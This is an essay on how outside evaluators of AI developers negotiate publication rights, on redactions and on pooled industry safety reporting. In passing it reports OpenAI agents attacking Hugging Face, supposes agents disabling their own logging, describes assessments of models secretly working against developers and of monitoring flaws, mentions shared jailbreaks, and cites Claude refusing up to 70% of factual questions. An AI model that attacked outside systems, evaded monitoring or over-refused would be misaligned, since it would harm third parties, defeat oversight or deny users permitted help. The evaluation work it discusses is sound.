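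Kramer suspects that the board may have removed findings that its staff had proposed. The SEC had recently replaced all but one of the board's members and cut its budget. He thinks the board is more likely to have intervened than the SEC, because the PCAOB normally publishes a redacted report while a firm appeals to the SEC, and no such reports appeared. He admits that this is speculation. Outsiders can't settle the question without the draft reports, which Congress could try to subpoena and the firms' clients could ask to see.

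The Fed itself chooses the scenario, runs the models and publishes the results. Outsiders could look for errors in the models if the Fed published them, but they would still lack the confidential loan data needed to repeat the test on a particular bank. Banks can ask the Fed to reconsider a result they think is too harsh. Like the accounting firms, they have the information and the motive to complain about severity, while the investors and depositors who would suffer from leniency have neither.

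The EU's AI Office is now best placed to check AI developers' summaries against their full reports, which it already receives from signatories of the Code of Practice. It could publish a short statement on whether each summary leaves out anything that would change a reader's view of the risk. To avoid the PCAOB's problem, it should also state how many findings changed after the developer objected, and why. Comparing the two documents would not reveal whether the full report is itself misleading, so the office would sometimes also need to examine the underlying test records.

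California has no equivalent yet because its officials receive only summaries. For now, Americans depend mostly on private evaluators such as METR, which generally see and publish only what their agreements with developers allow.

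## Agreeing with outside evaluators what they may publish

In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They are embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer with access to its models, data and staff. They will learn a lot that Anthropic doesn't want its rivals to know, so before the work starts, the two sides should agree on what METR can publish. An evaluator that discovers a bad term halfway through can only accept it or abandon months of work.

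### The terms to settle

The contract should say who decides what the report concludes. A company with a veto has a lot of influence even if it never uses the veto, because the evaluator knows that a harsh draft may never be published. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is METR's assessment of part of Anthropic's August report, written on terms that let Anthropic veto the review or redact any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions while the company was checking the text. That is reassuring about this review, but readers would not see a review that a company had vetoed.

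A company that cannot veto a report can still remove most of its substance if it may redact on broad grounds. Under the terms of METR's study of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, Anthropic could remove any non-public information. Almost everything an evaluator learns inside a company is non-public, so Anthropic could have removed nearly all the new evidence. A narrower contract lists the categories of information the company may remove. It should also forbid redacting a finding because it is unfavourable, as Apollo Research's terms with OpenAI do.

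The evaluator should be free to tell readers that the company removed something and whether the conclusions depend on it. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, lacked this freedom in a pilot at OpenAI in the summer of 2026. Each sent one researcher to test the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary, according to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose any redactions.

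Without a deadline, a company can bury a finding by taking months to check it for secrets. The OpenAI pilot ended on August 11 and the summary came out on October 22, ten weeks later. Some delay was reasonable, since OpenAI needed time to fix the weaknesses. A contract could give the company two weeks to list its redactions and let the evaluator publish after that, with a longer period for security flaws that are not yet fixed.

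Interviews with staff are harder to handle. On October 14, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews, along with timely publication and openness about redactions and access limits. Under Apollo's terms with OpenAI, Apollo can't publish information from discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently, according to Apollo's announcement, which Mowshowitz quotes.

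Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that someone switched off a monitor for a week during training. Apollo can look for the gap in the logs and, if it finds nothing, ask OpenAI to confirm the story. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can't publish what the engineer said, but it can tell readers that it asked for an attestation and didn't get one, and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule keeps rumours and honest mistakes out of the report, but it also lets OpenAI hold back information that people share only in conversation.

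Developers also worry that evaluators will carry secrets to competitors. Reuters reported in October that negotiators were discussing having company employees observe evaluators at work and barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. OpenAI already accompanied the two researchers in its summer pilot and kept the devices it issued them on the premises. Observation makes sense in a server room but would ruin a private interview, since few employees will criticise their managers in front of a colleague who might report it.

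A ban on working for rivals should apply to individuals, not whole organisations. Few organisations can do this work, and by mid-November METR had agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI. An organisation-wide ban would have forced METR to choose between them and made its report on four companies impossible. Internal barriers are a better solution. METR sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, gives unreleased models animal codenames and lets only the researchers on an evaluation see what the model writes.

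These precautions also prevent some of the best-informed people outside the companies from speaking freely about them. METR tells its staff not to use non-public information when commenting on developers, and to avoid sweeping statements, such as that no company is close to some ability, except in official communications. This is sensible for a group that keeps several companies' secrets.

Finally, the contract should protect evaluators from retaliation. More than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, have signed a public letter that lists independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation as evaluators' minimum conditions. A developer can retaliate without suing, by not inviting the evaluator back. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". A contract can't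 force a developer to renew, but it can set a minimum term and let the evaluator publish its findings and its reason for leaving if the developer ends the work early.

### How METR and Redwood edited their Hugging Face report

METR and Redwood published an independent report in August 2026 on how OpenAI's agents came to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI redacted non-public information from it. The two non-profits also edited its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback, according to Reuters. They said nothing else important to their conclusions was missing and stood by their findings.

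A change of emphasis can matter as much as a redaction. Moving a finding from the first page to the fifteenth removes no facts, but fewer journalists will mention it. Readers can't judge how much the edits softened the report unless they see the earlier draft.

METR and Redwood acknowledged that, in drafting, editing and redacting their report, they took into account the risk that a harsh report would deter developers from inviting evaluators in after a serious incident. The worry is fair, because OpenAI let them in voluntarily and another company might not. But an evaluator with this worry will soften its criticism without the company asking, and no contract term can prevent that. The pressure would be much weaker if the law required developers to let investigators in after such an incident.

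The investigation also shows why a contract should define access by the records the evaluator needs rather than by the number of days. METR and Redwood had planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six over three visits. They got a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data. If they had stopped after two days, they would have written the report without those transcripts. They praised the access that OpenAI eventually gave them.

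### How the terms changed

Outside evaluators used to rely much more on what developers chose to tell them. Before OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, METR tested the model and sent the company an "assurance checklist". OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that the test results weren't misleading, according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). An evaluator inside the company could compare answers like these with internal records.

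Some evaluators could already read redacted material. In October 2025, METR reviewed both the redacted and unredacted drafts of Anthropic's pilot risk report and commented publicly on the company's redaction choices. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* mentions another Anthropic report for which METR had read five passages missing from the public version. The argument in 2026 was mostly about publishing what evaluators learned from the unredacted text.

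In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that embedded evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI said the evaluators should have "editorial independence". But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that, as recently as October 5, both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. One of them said that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have changed by October 8.

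Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said the account did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, conclusions and what they published, but it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators until they had built a working relationship. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions. The summer pilot did not follow that practice, because METR and Redwood couldn't disclose redactions independently.

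Reuters also saw a contract that bars an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Such terms are normal when a technology company hires an outside firm, but they are less suitable when that firm is supposed to warn the public.

On October 15, Anthropic announced three tiers of access for outside evaluators. Evaluators in the first tier do narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Those in the second get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may challenge in public. The third adds employee-like access, and METR is the only evaluator in it. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can redact categories including customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. METR can explain and dispute a redaction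 as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information.

These are much better terms than a veto, although Anthropic decides who gets them. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in the first tier and is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August risk report. Anthropic will consider giving it more access and more freedom to publish after the review, so SecureBio has a reason not to displease Anthropic in what it writes.

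OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on November 16. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their assignments:

- Apollo Research will assess whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) and carry out a separate assessment of its monitoring.
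- Transluce will look for gaps in the alignment tests that OpenAI runs after the main stage of training.
- Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers, and publish some of what it learns.

Apollo has published the most detail about its terms. It will have six people inside OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports, each listing the questions Apollo couldn't assess. METR will set its own priorities, but within one training run and the access limits it agrees on with OpenAI.

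Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September. He has a point, because an evaluator who can look freely around a company may find a problem that nobody thought to include in the assignment, while one limited to a single training run can miss whatever happens in the next. He also thinks that Goodfire's assignment looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI, which is useful but not the same as independent assessment.

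| Arrangement | What the evaluator can publish | What the company can redact | Can the evaluator disclose redactions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's review of Anthropic's misalignment section, published October 2026 on older terms | A review, unless Anthropic vetoes it | Any part | METR reported that there were none |
| METR and Redwood's pilot at OpenAI, July to August 2026 | A broad summary | Sensitive information | Not independently |
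| METR's study of acceleration at Anthropic, August to October 2026 | A report with its main conclusions | Any non-public information | Yes, and whether findings depend on them |
| METR embedded at Anthropic, from October 2026 | Findings on risks, incidents and practices, with no veto | Narrowly defined categories | Yes, and it can dispute them publicly |
| Apollo at OpenAI, from November 2026 | Two reports, using staff discussions only with attestation or independent proof | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | Yes, and how they affect its conclusions |

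### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's study of acceleration at Anthropic, published on November 5, is the best example so far of how much a company can remove from a report by an evaluator it trusts. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it from August 12 to October 29, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic didn't pay METR but gave it free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse data.

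METR wanted to know whether Anthropic's progress had sped up, how much of the change was due to AI, and whether anything was likely to prevent further acceleration. Mowshowitz quotes METR's summary of its access in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The data included benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute figures, staff surveys, and internal documents about research that AI did on its own, and METR also held about 15 interviews. Two of Anthropic's leading specialists on the question met often with METR and helped with the analysis. Anthropic refused a few requests it considered too sensitive, and the interviews avoided some topics for the same reason.

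The public report gives METR's main conclusion, that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. It guesses that AI caused most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. The report also includes Anthropic's benchmark trend and some results from staff polls. According to The Indian Express, employees using the company's most capable internal model reported being on average around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI.

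METR sent Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including the detailed list of the data METR used and the analysis of possible bottlenecks. The full report also estimated how much of the acceleration came from computing power, from data and from better algorithms. METR could say publicly and with confidence that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but the redactions limited how much detail it could give.

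METR used its right to disclose the redactions and included a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. Some of the redactions were hard to describe without giving away the secret. METR says the table and its notes in the text cover every redaction that mattered to its conclusions. This is much better than the catch-all sentences in Anthropic's own reports, because readers can at least see which parts of the argument they must take on trust.

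Readers of METR's report have to take a lot on trust. For instance, METR writes that it saw no evidence of serious bottlenecks in the next 12 months. This may be the report's most alarming finding, since it means that progress could keep accelerating. METR also admits that its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it got more detailed information. The analysis is missing from the report, so readers can't tell whether the last change was right. It might also have helped explain why staff who report being 12 times as productive are improving the models only about twice as fast.

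Readers can't answer the main question from the published numbers either. METR got accelerations between 1.1 and 2.9 when it analysed Anthropic's benchmark scores in other reasonable ways, and 1.4 when it included models from every developer. That last result could mean that Anthropic's older scores were misleadingly low, or that other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks. METR settled on about two after seeing unpublished evidence, and outsiders can't tell how much that evidence changed the estimate.

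Mowshowitz takes METR to be implying that the hidden case is stronger than the public one. That may be right, but METR also writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German translation of the report's opening, also mentions disagreement within the team, with most but not all of the METR staff who worked on the project holding the "twice as fast" view. Outside experts who saw the evidence might have split the same way or found an interpretation that METR missed. METR concedes that the public has to rely on its judgement more than it considers ideal.

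Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat. He accepted that Anthropic had redacted a lot and that this makes METR's work harder to check. But he argued that publishing exactly what is driving the speedup would reveal commercially sensitive information and help other developers go faster, which would increase the risks METR is worried about. He said Anthropic was still weighing this tradeoff and planned to publish its own analysis.

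The safety argument is serious. If a report explained how to double the pace of AI research, a reckless developer could follow it, and publishing a warning about acceleration would then cause more of it. But the argument also suited Anthropic commercially, because the company was about to sell shares to the public and wanted to stay ahead of its rivals. Anthropic described the redactions as removing confidential information that could accelerate other developers, which fits both motives equally well.

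McCandlish's argument is also a reason to keep the full report from other developers, but not from everyone. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress subpoena it. A few legislators and technical staff could then check METR's judgement without giving rivals a recipe, as long as nobody leaked the report.

The study did not test the terms that Anthropic announced in October. McCandlish said the work began well before the embedded evaluators and was separate from them. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the study, a much broader right than it now has over METR's embedded team. Whether the new terms will let METR publish more depends on how Anthropic interprets their narrow categories. A training method isn't customer data or legal advice, but a company could interpret "model architecture" to cover quite a lot.

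### What the August risk report left out

METR also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. The public version said only that AI had not yet doubled the pace of research, while the private version estimated that AI had sped it up by a factor of just under two, as Brinsa reported.

The public sentence matched Anthropic's best guess, so it would be unfair to call it a lie. But it fits a speedup of 1.2 or 1.5 just as well as METR's figure of 1.97. In a year, a company makes 18 months of progress at 1.5 times the old pace and almost 24 months at 1.97 times. The sentence also presented an uncertain estimate as certain. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reported that Anthropic did not yet believe its work was moving twice as fast, which was a fair summary of the public report.

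The difference matters because a doubling is part of Anthropic's test for its automated-research threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low. But METR thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, and that the public report understated the acceleration overall. A reader of the public report would have thought the threshold was further away than Anthropic believed.

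The threshold also depends on how much of the acceleration is due to AI, which makes it even harder for outsiders to check. If the pace has exactly doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, by simple addition AI alone has raised the pace to 1.8 times the old one, just short of a doubling. If AI accounts for all of the increase, Anthropic has reached the threshold. METR's 80% is a guess, and readers can see little of the evidence behind it. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, read the November study alongside Anthropic's policy and thought the company appeared to have already crossed the threshold.

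METR's review appeared almost three months after the risk report. By then, Anthropic had finished training two more models, so the correction was less relevant. Evaluators can avoid this delay by reviewing the draft before publication. METR did so with the pilot risk report in 2025, and both the report and the review went through several revisions as a result. A contract could give the evaluator a week with the public and private drafts and let it publish any unresolved objection on the same day as the report, which would have given readers the "roughly two" figure in August.

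### Publishing evidence as well as verdicts

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that evaluators should publish as much of the evidence behind their conclusions as possible. Readers would still have to trust that an evaluator such as METR wasn't lying, but they could form their own view of the hard scientific questions. When she wrote this in September, companies and politicians often discussed using evaluators to verify developers' safety claims. Cotra thinks this is premature, because most of the claims are too vague to verify and there is no settled method for measuring the risk that people lose control of AI. She thinks evaluators can do more good for now by investigating and producing evidence.

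She expects published evidence to help in three ways. Companies could learn about one another's safety work in enough detail to copy it, whereas social and legal obstacles make it difficult for them to share that detail privately. Scientists outside the industry, who have less to gain from moving quickly than the companies' staff, could join the debate over safety standards. Outsiders could also check the evaluators' work. If METR published only a verdict, nobody could tell a careful investigation from a lenient one, and a developer could hire whichever evaluator was most likely to approve.

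Cotra accepts that trade secrets and limited staff time make complete openness impossible. The Hugging Face report, for example, has an appendix on methods but doesn't include the prompts or code. She still thinks a careful reader can interpret that report about as well as she can. METR acknowledges that the November study doesn't meet this standard.

The information Cotra wants competitors to learn is mostly different from what McCandlish is afraid they will learn. She wants companies to copy each other's monitoring and alignment methods, while he is hiding the causes of faster research. An evaluator's contract could therefore let the company redact how it makes models more capable, but not how it monitors them or how often the monitoring fails, except for flaws that an attacker could still use.

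Some evidence is both commercially sensitive and relevant to safety. For example, rivals can learn how far a developer has automated its research from the number of research tasks that AI completes without supervision, and everyone else can learn how much work nobody is watching. A developer and an evaluator can argue for weeks about whether to publish that number, so they should decide who has the final say before the evaluation starts.

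## Publishing results jointly with competitors

A company that doesn't want its name beside a bad result may still agree to publish it in a pooled report, which combines findings from several companies, often without identifying which finding belongs to whom. The companies usually send their data to a trusted outside intermediary, which keeps each company's data confidential and releases only agreed results. Airlines, carmakers, nuclear plants and drug companies have all run such pools for years. AI developers are easier to identify in a pool because there are so few of them.

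### Airlines

In 2007, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and a few airlines set up Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS). Airlines contribute flight recorder data and the reports that pilots file about mistakes and close calls. MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, removes identifying details, combines the data with radar tracks and weather records, and looks for hazards across the whole aviation system. McCollum's *Pioneering Partnership Celebrates 15 Years of Advancing Aviation Safety* reports 46 member airlines, which account for more than 99% of US airline operations.

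Airlines share embarrassing data because the rules protect them. According to ASIAS, each airline owns the data it submits, no other member can open it directly, and nobody may use it to punish anyone. In return, members see the results of joint studies and can compare their own records with an anonymous benchmark. An airline might learn that its crews approach the runway too fast more often than most, but not which airline's crews do it least.

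The public mostly learns of ASIAS's conclusions through FAA warnings based on them. In a 2018 warning listed by ASIAS, the FAA said that planes taking off from San Francisco could overrun the runway if their crews had used performance figures for the wrong runway. Pilots could act on that warning without knowing which airlines' crews had made the mistake.

The pool did not prevent the collision of an airliner and an Army helicopter near Washington's Reagan National Airport on January 29, 2025, which killed 67 people. Jennifer Homendy, who chairs the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigated the collision, told Congress in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (2026) that airline pilots had filed 85 reports about close calls between helicopters and airplanes near the airport from February 2020 to October 2024. ASIAS also had access to automatic measurements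 of how close aircraft came to each other, but nobody there was actively monitoring those measurements. About 390 times a month, one FAA system recorded an airplane and a helicopter within a nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other. PSA, the airline involved, belonged to ASIAS but couldn't see that system's data, and the Army did not take part in ASIAS.

Secrecy was only part of the problem, since the FAA's own air traffic organisation had most of the data and missed the danger too. But secrecy gave outsiders no chance to notice what the insiders had overlooked. The NTSB (2026) has asked the FAA to create a public database of close encounters and their locations, and to tell operators promptly when their aircraft are involved in one. Helicopter operators around Washington were largely unaware that they kept setting off collision alarms in airliners, and one that found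 out changed its procedures. A pool that publishes only general lessons needs a way to tell a member when a lesson is about them.

### Carmakers

The Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS) adapts the airline model to cars, again with MITRE as the intermediary. Its members are the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety, and 11 carmakers with nearly 80% of the American market. The carmakers supply lists of each vehicle's safety features, and MITRE links these to police crash reports.

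Every member sees the combined results, and each carmaker also gets private benchmarks for its own vehicles. MITRE's *Partnering to Advance Traffic Safety* (2025) says the government sees only the combined results, so the regulator can't use the pooled data to find out which carmaker's brakes perform worst.

The public gets reports on the industry as a whole. A study released in January 2025 covered 98 million vehicles and found that automatic emergency braking cut front-to-rear crashes by 49%. The effect grew from 46% for the oldest models in the study to 52% for the newest, according to PARTS's *Largest Automatic Emergency Braking Study Finds Systems Improving Over Time*. The researchers knew whether each car left the factory with the feature, but not whether the driver had turned it off. The study is useful evidence that the technology works, but it doesn't help anyone choose between a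 Toyota and a Ford.

PARTS makes decisions by consensus, with one vote for each member, and carmakers can leave at any time, according to NHTSA's *PARTS*. A single carmaker can therefore block a study it dislikes. Nissan is a member but was not among the nine carmakers that contributed to the 2025 study. The announcement gave no reason, so readers can't tell whether the explanation is something mundane, such as a late data transfer.

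### Nuclear plants and drug companies

American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, and every US utility with a nuclear plant belongs to it. INPO sends teams to inspect each plant and pressures utilities mainly by embarrassing them in front of their peers. Chief executives must attend a meeting about the evaluations, where those with poorly performing plants answer to the others (Claims Journal, 2010). INPO also alerts members to problems at other plants.

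None of the plant evaluations are public. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, can read them, but its 1990 procedures barred inspectors from taking copies away or using the evaluations as a basis for action. The closest thing to published results is outside research on INPO. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reports that a 1998 MIT study linked INPO's work to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full power. US reactors ran about 60% of the time a year after the accident and more than 90% by 2010. INPO probably contributed to this increase, as did the regulator and the utilities' wish to sell more electricity.

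Private sharing also reduced what the regulator told the public. GAO's *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), an audit for Congress, found about 12 cases in two years in which the NRC dropped a public notice because INPO had already alerted the industry. In one case, staff at three plants had set relief valves incorrectly. INPO's warning reached the plants but not the people living near them. GAO recommended that the NRC issue its notices anyway. The issue has come up again because the NRC plans to reduce plant inspections, and its chair, Ho Nieh, has defended many of the agency's changes by pointing to the industry's strong safety culture. Nieh told Camacho that INPO's reviews, which the public can't read, are "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does".

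The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) depends on its members believing that an accident at one company would ruin them all. Reactor startups seem less convinced of this. Of nine companies in a federal pilot program for new reactors, only one had joined INPO's program for suppliers by April 2026. AI developers resemble the startups in this respect, and they also compete for the same customers, which American utilities mostly didn't do when they founded INPO.

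Drug companies' archives hold reports on thousands of animal safety tests, many of them on drugs the companies later abandoned. Between 2010 and 2016, 13 companies pooled such reports through eTOX, a project funded by the industry and the European Union. Lhasa Limited, a British non-profit, held the data as an "honest broker". Each company chose which studies to contribute, so it could share studies of failed drugs while withholding those of promising ones. Members could search about 8,000 studies of nearly 2,000 compounds. The public got scientific papers, including one in 2018 with early models for predicting liver damage from a compound's chemical structure.

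The age of the data made it much easier for drug companies to share toxicity reports. A rival can learn very little about a company's current plans from a report on a drug the company dropped in 1998. AI evaluation results lose their commercial value much faster, so developers could pool detailed results for last year's models with little harm to their business. However, those results are also less useful for judging the dangers of this year's models.

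| Pool | Members | What members see | What the public sees | A published result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASIAS | The FAA, 46 airlines and many smaller operators | Joint studies, and their own record against an anonymous norm | FAA warnings based on the findings | Planes could overrun a San Francisco runway if crews used figures for the wrong one |
| PARTS | NHTSA and 11 carmakers | Combined results, and private benchmarks for each carmaker | Reports on the industry as a whole | Automatic braking cut front-to-rear crashes by 49% |
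| INPO | Every US utility with a nuclear plant | Evaluations of their plants and alerts about problems elsewhere | No plant evaluations | None from the evaluations, but an MIT study linked INPO's work to fewer shutdowns |
| eTOX | 13 drug companies | A searchable database of animal studies | Scientific papers | Early models for predicting liver damage |

### What AI developers have shared

Members of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body that drew up the reporting tiers for biological tests, signed an agreement to exchange safety information in March 2025. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists what it covers:

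- flaws in models, such as ways to get past their safeguards
- threats from people trying to steal or manipulate models
- abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks

Only member companies receive the information shared through the Frontier Model Forum. By February 2026, they had exchanged collections of jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safeguards) and ways to improve safety procedures, according to the Forum's *Progress Update*. The Forum also planned a trial with developers outside the group. Sharing jailbreaks privately is valuable because one that works on one model often works on others, and publishing it would help attackers. But the update didn't include the number of flaws members had shared or identify who had shared or fixed them, so outsiders can't tell how much members use the exchange.

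In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's models, and both published the results under the models' names. Anonymity was impossible with only two companies. OpenAI reported that Anthropic's Claude models refused to answer as many as 70% of the questions in a test of factual accuracy, while OpenAI's own o3 and o4-mini refused less often but made more mistakes. The exercise gave away few secrets because the models were already on sale, though each company relaxed some safeguards for the other's testers. Competitors are well qualified to test each other's models and have a motive to find faults, but each knows that the other is about to publish results too, which may encourage both to soften their criticism.

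A government can also act as the intermediary. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests many models before release, published a report on trends in December 2025 that covered more than 30 models but did not attach names to the results. In one comparison, AISI's experts took about ten minutes to find a jailbreak that worked across a range of dangerous biology questions on one model, and more than seven hours to find one for a model released six months later. Readers could see that safeguards can improve a great deal in half a year, but they couldn't tell which developer had released the weaker model. Naming that model would also have shown criminals which one to target.

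Because the law defines critical safety incidents narrowly, the anonymous summaries that California's Legislature will receive from 2027 may describe only one or two a year. Removing the developer's name won't hide much if newspapers have already covered the incident. For other incidents, the state may have to leave out so much detail to protect the developer's identity that legislators can't learn anything from the summary.

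### METR's report on four companies

In May 2026, METR published the most ambitious pooled report on AI so far with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, covering the risks from AI agents that the companies use internally. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) explains how the process worked.

Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, the text those models generate while reasoning, and non-public information about how the company used and monitored them. METR wrote a private report for each company. The company then decided which non-public facts about itself METR could publish, and could ask METR to remove a fact or present it without the company's name. Finally, METR wrote the public report and sent the companies a draft a week before publication. It made minor edits in response, but no company had a right to approve the text.

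Denying companies a veto over publication is even more important in a pooled report than in a report on one company. Under PARTS's consensus rule, Meta could have blocked the publication of findings about Google. METR's terms instead let each company control only its own secrets.

The companies still had a lot of influence. METR noted redactions only if it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, a judgement it admits was subjective. It removed some supporting details without marking where they had been. It also set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, avoided inviting obvious comparisons between companies, and sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. METR explained that it depends on good relationships with the companies. Its openness is welcome, but it deliberately wrote the report so that readers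 can't compare the companies' safety, even roughly.

Any company could also leave without METR telling anyone, at any point before it approved the use of its non-public information. This made it easier for companies to agree to an unprecedented experiment, but it also means that outsiders cannot rule out that a fifth company joined, saw its private findings and left. METR tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026 and thinks future assessments should have clearer standards on what companies disclose.

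Removing a company's name from a finding offers limited protection when the report lists only four participants. Suppose a pooled report mentions that agents at one company had disabled their own logging. A reader with no other information has a one in four chance of guessing the company. An employee of another participant who can rule out their own company has a one in three chance, and may improve on that by remembering which rival recently hired several logging specialists.

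### What an average gives away

Numbers can be even easier to trace. Suppose four invented companies, A, B, C and D, take the same test of whether a model can carry out a cyberattack. They score 20%, 30%, 40% and 70%, so a higher score means a more dangerous model. The intermediary publishes only the average:

(20 + 30 + 40 + 70) / 4 = 40%

D then leaves, and the next edition gives an average of 30% for the other three, whose models haven't changed. Anyone can now work out D's score. Four scores averaging 40% add up to 160, and three averaging 30% add up to 90, so D scored 160 − 90 = 70%. In general, if n members have an average of P before one leaves and Q afterwards, the member that left scored nP − (n − 1)Q.

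Rounding hides D's score only if it is coarse. If the intermediary rounds both averages to the nearest whole number, D's score must lie between about 66.5% and 73.5%, a range narrow enough to be useful to a rival. If it rounds them to the nearest ten, D could have scored anything from 35% to 100%, but readers can no longer tell whether the group's average changed by one point or by 19.

Even if the same companies take part in every edition, a published average can reveal how much one company's score changed. If the average of four companies rises from 40% to 45%, and only B has released a new model since the last edition, B's score must have gone up by 20 points.

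Members learn more than the public because they know their own scores. With the original average of 40%, A can subtract its 20 from the total of 160 and work out that the other three average about 47%. This tells A that it is well behind and that at least one rival scored about 47% or more. If A and B share their scores with each other, they can work out that C and D average 55%. If A, B and C all share theirs, they can calculate D's exact score.

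The other companies in a pool might not need to conspire to expose a developer's score. If A, B and C publish their scores on this test in their system cards, any reader can work out the remaining developer's score from the pooled average. A developer that joins a pool therefore depends on its competitors' discretion, including in what they publish later. Cryptographic methods can let companies calculate an average without showing anyone their individual scores, but the average would still reveal just as much.

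The intermediary could instead publish the median, which is the middle score or, with four companies, the average of the middle two. Here, the median would be 35% with D and 30% without it, so a reader could infer only that D scored 40% or more. But the median also hides the most important result, the highest score. It would still be 35% if D's model had scored 100%. A typical figure is informative for airlines because they fly similar aircraft in the same airspace and share many of the same hazards. But one unusually dangerous AI model could cause a catastrophe however little danger the other three posed.

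D's exit also made the group look safer by lowering the average from 40% to 30%, although D's model is still in use and as dangerous as before. If D had left silently before the first edition, readers would have seen only the 30% and had no reason to doubt it. Companies with good scores have little reason to leave, so exits will tend to lower the published average. A larger group would reduce this effect, but there aren't many more frontier developers to invite.

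A better rule would let companies leave without being named only before testing starts. A company that left later could keep its details secret, but the report would state that it had taken part and withdrawn. Some companies would refuse to join on those terms. The intermediary could at least publish how many companies began and how many finished, although in such a small industry people would soon guess who was missing.

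### Competition law

Competitors can break the law by exchanging information even if they never agree on a price. In the United States, the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, which can include agreements to share data. In *Todd v. Exxon* (2001), a federal appeals court revived a case against oil companies that had exchanged salary data. The court asked how recent the data were, how easily a reader could link them to particular employers, and whether the public could see them.

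Sharing safety scores can raise antitrust concerns even though they are not prices, because some scores reveal when a product is coming. If a developer learns from pooled results that its rivals' next models are weak, it might delay its own or charge more for its current one. Publishing the pooled results reduces this concern, because customers see the same figures as the companies. A private exchange like the Forum's lacks this defence, which is presumably one reason the Forum limits the subjects it covers and emphasises antitrust compliance.

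In 1996, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) issued policy statements on health care that created a "safety zone" for surveys of prices and wages. The agencies would not normally challenge a survey if a third party managed it, the data were more than three months old, and at least five providers contributed to each statistic, with none accounting for more than 25% of it. These thresholds applied only to health care, but companies in other industries used to follow them as a rule of thumb.

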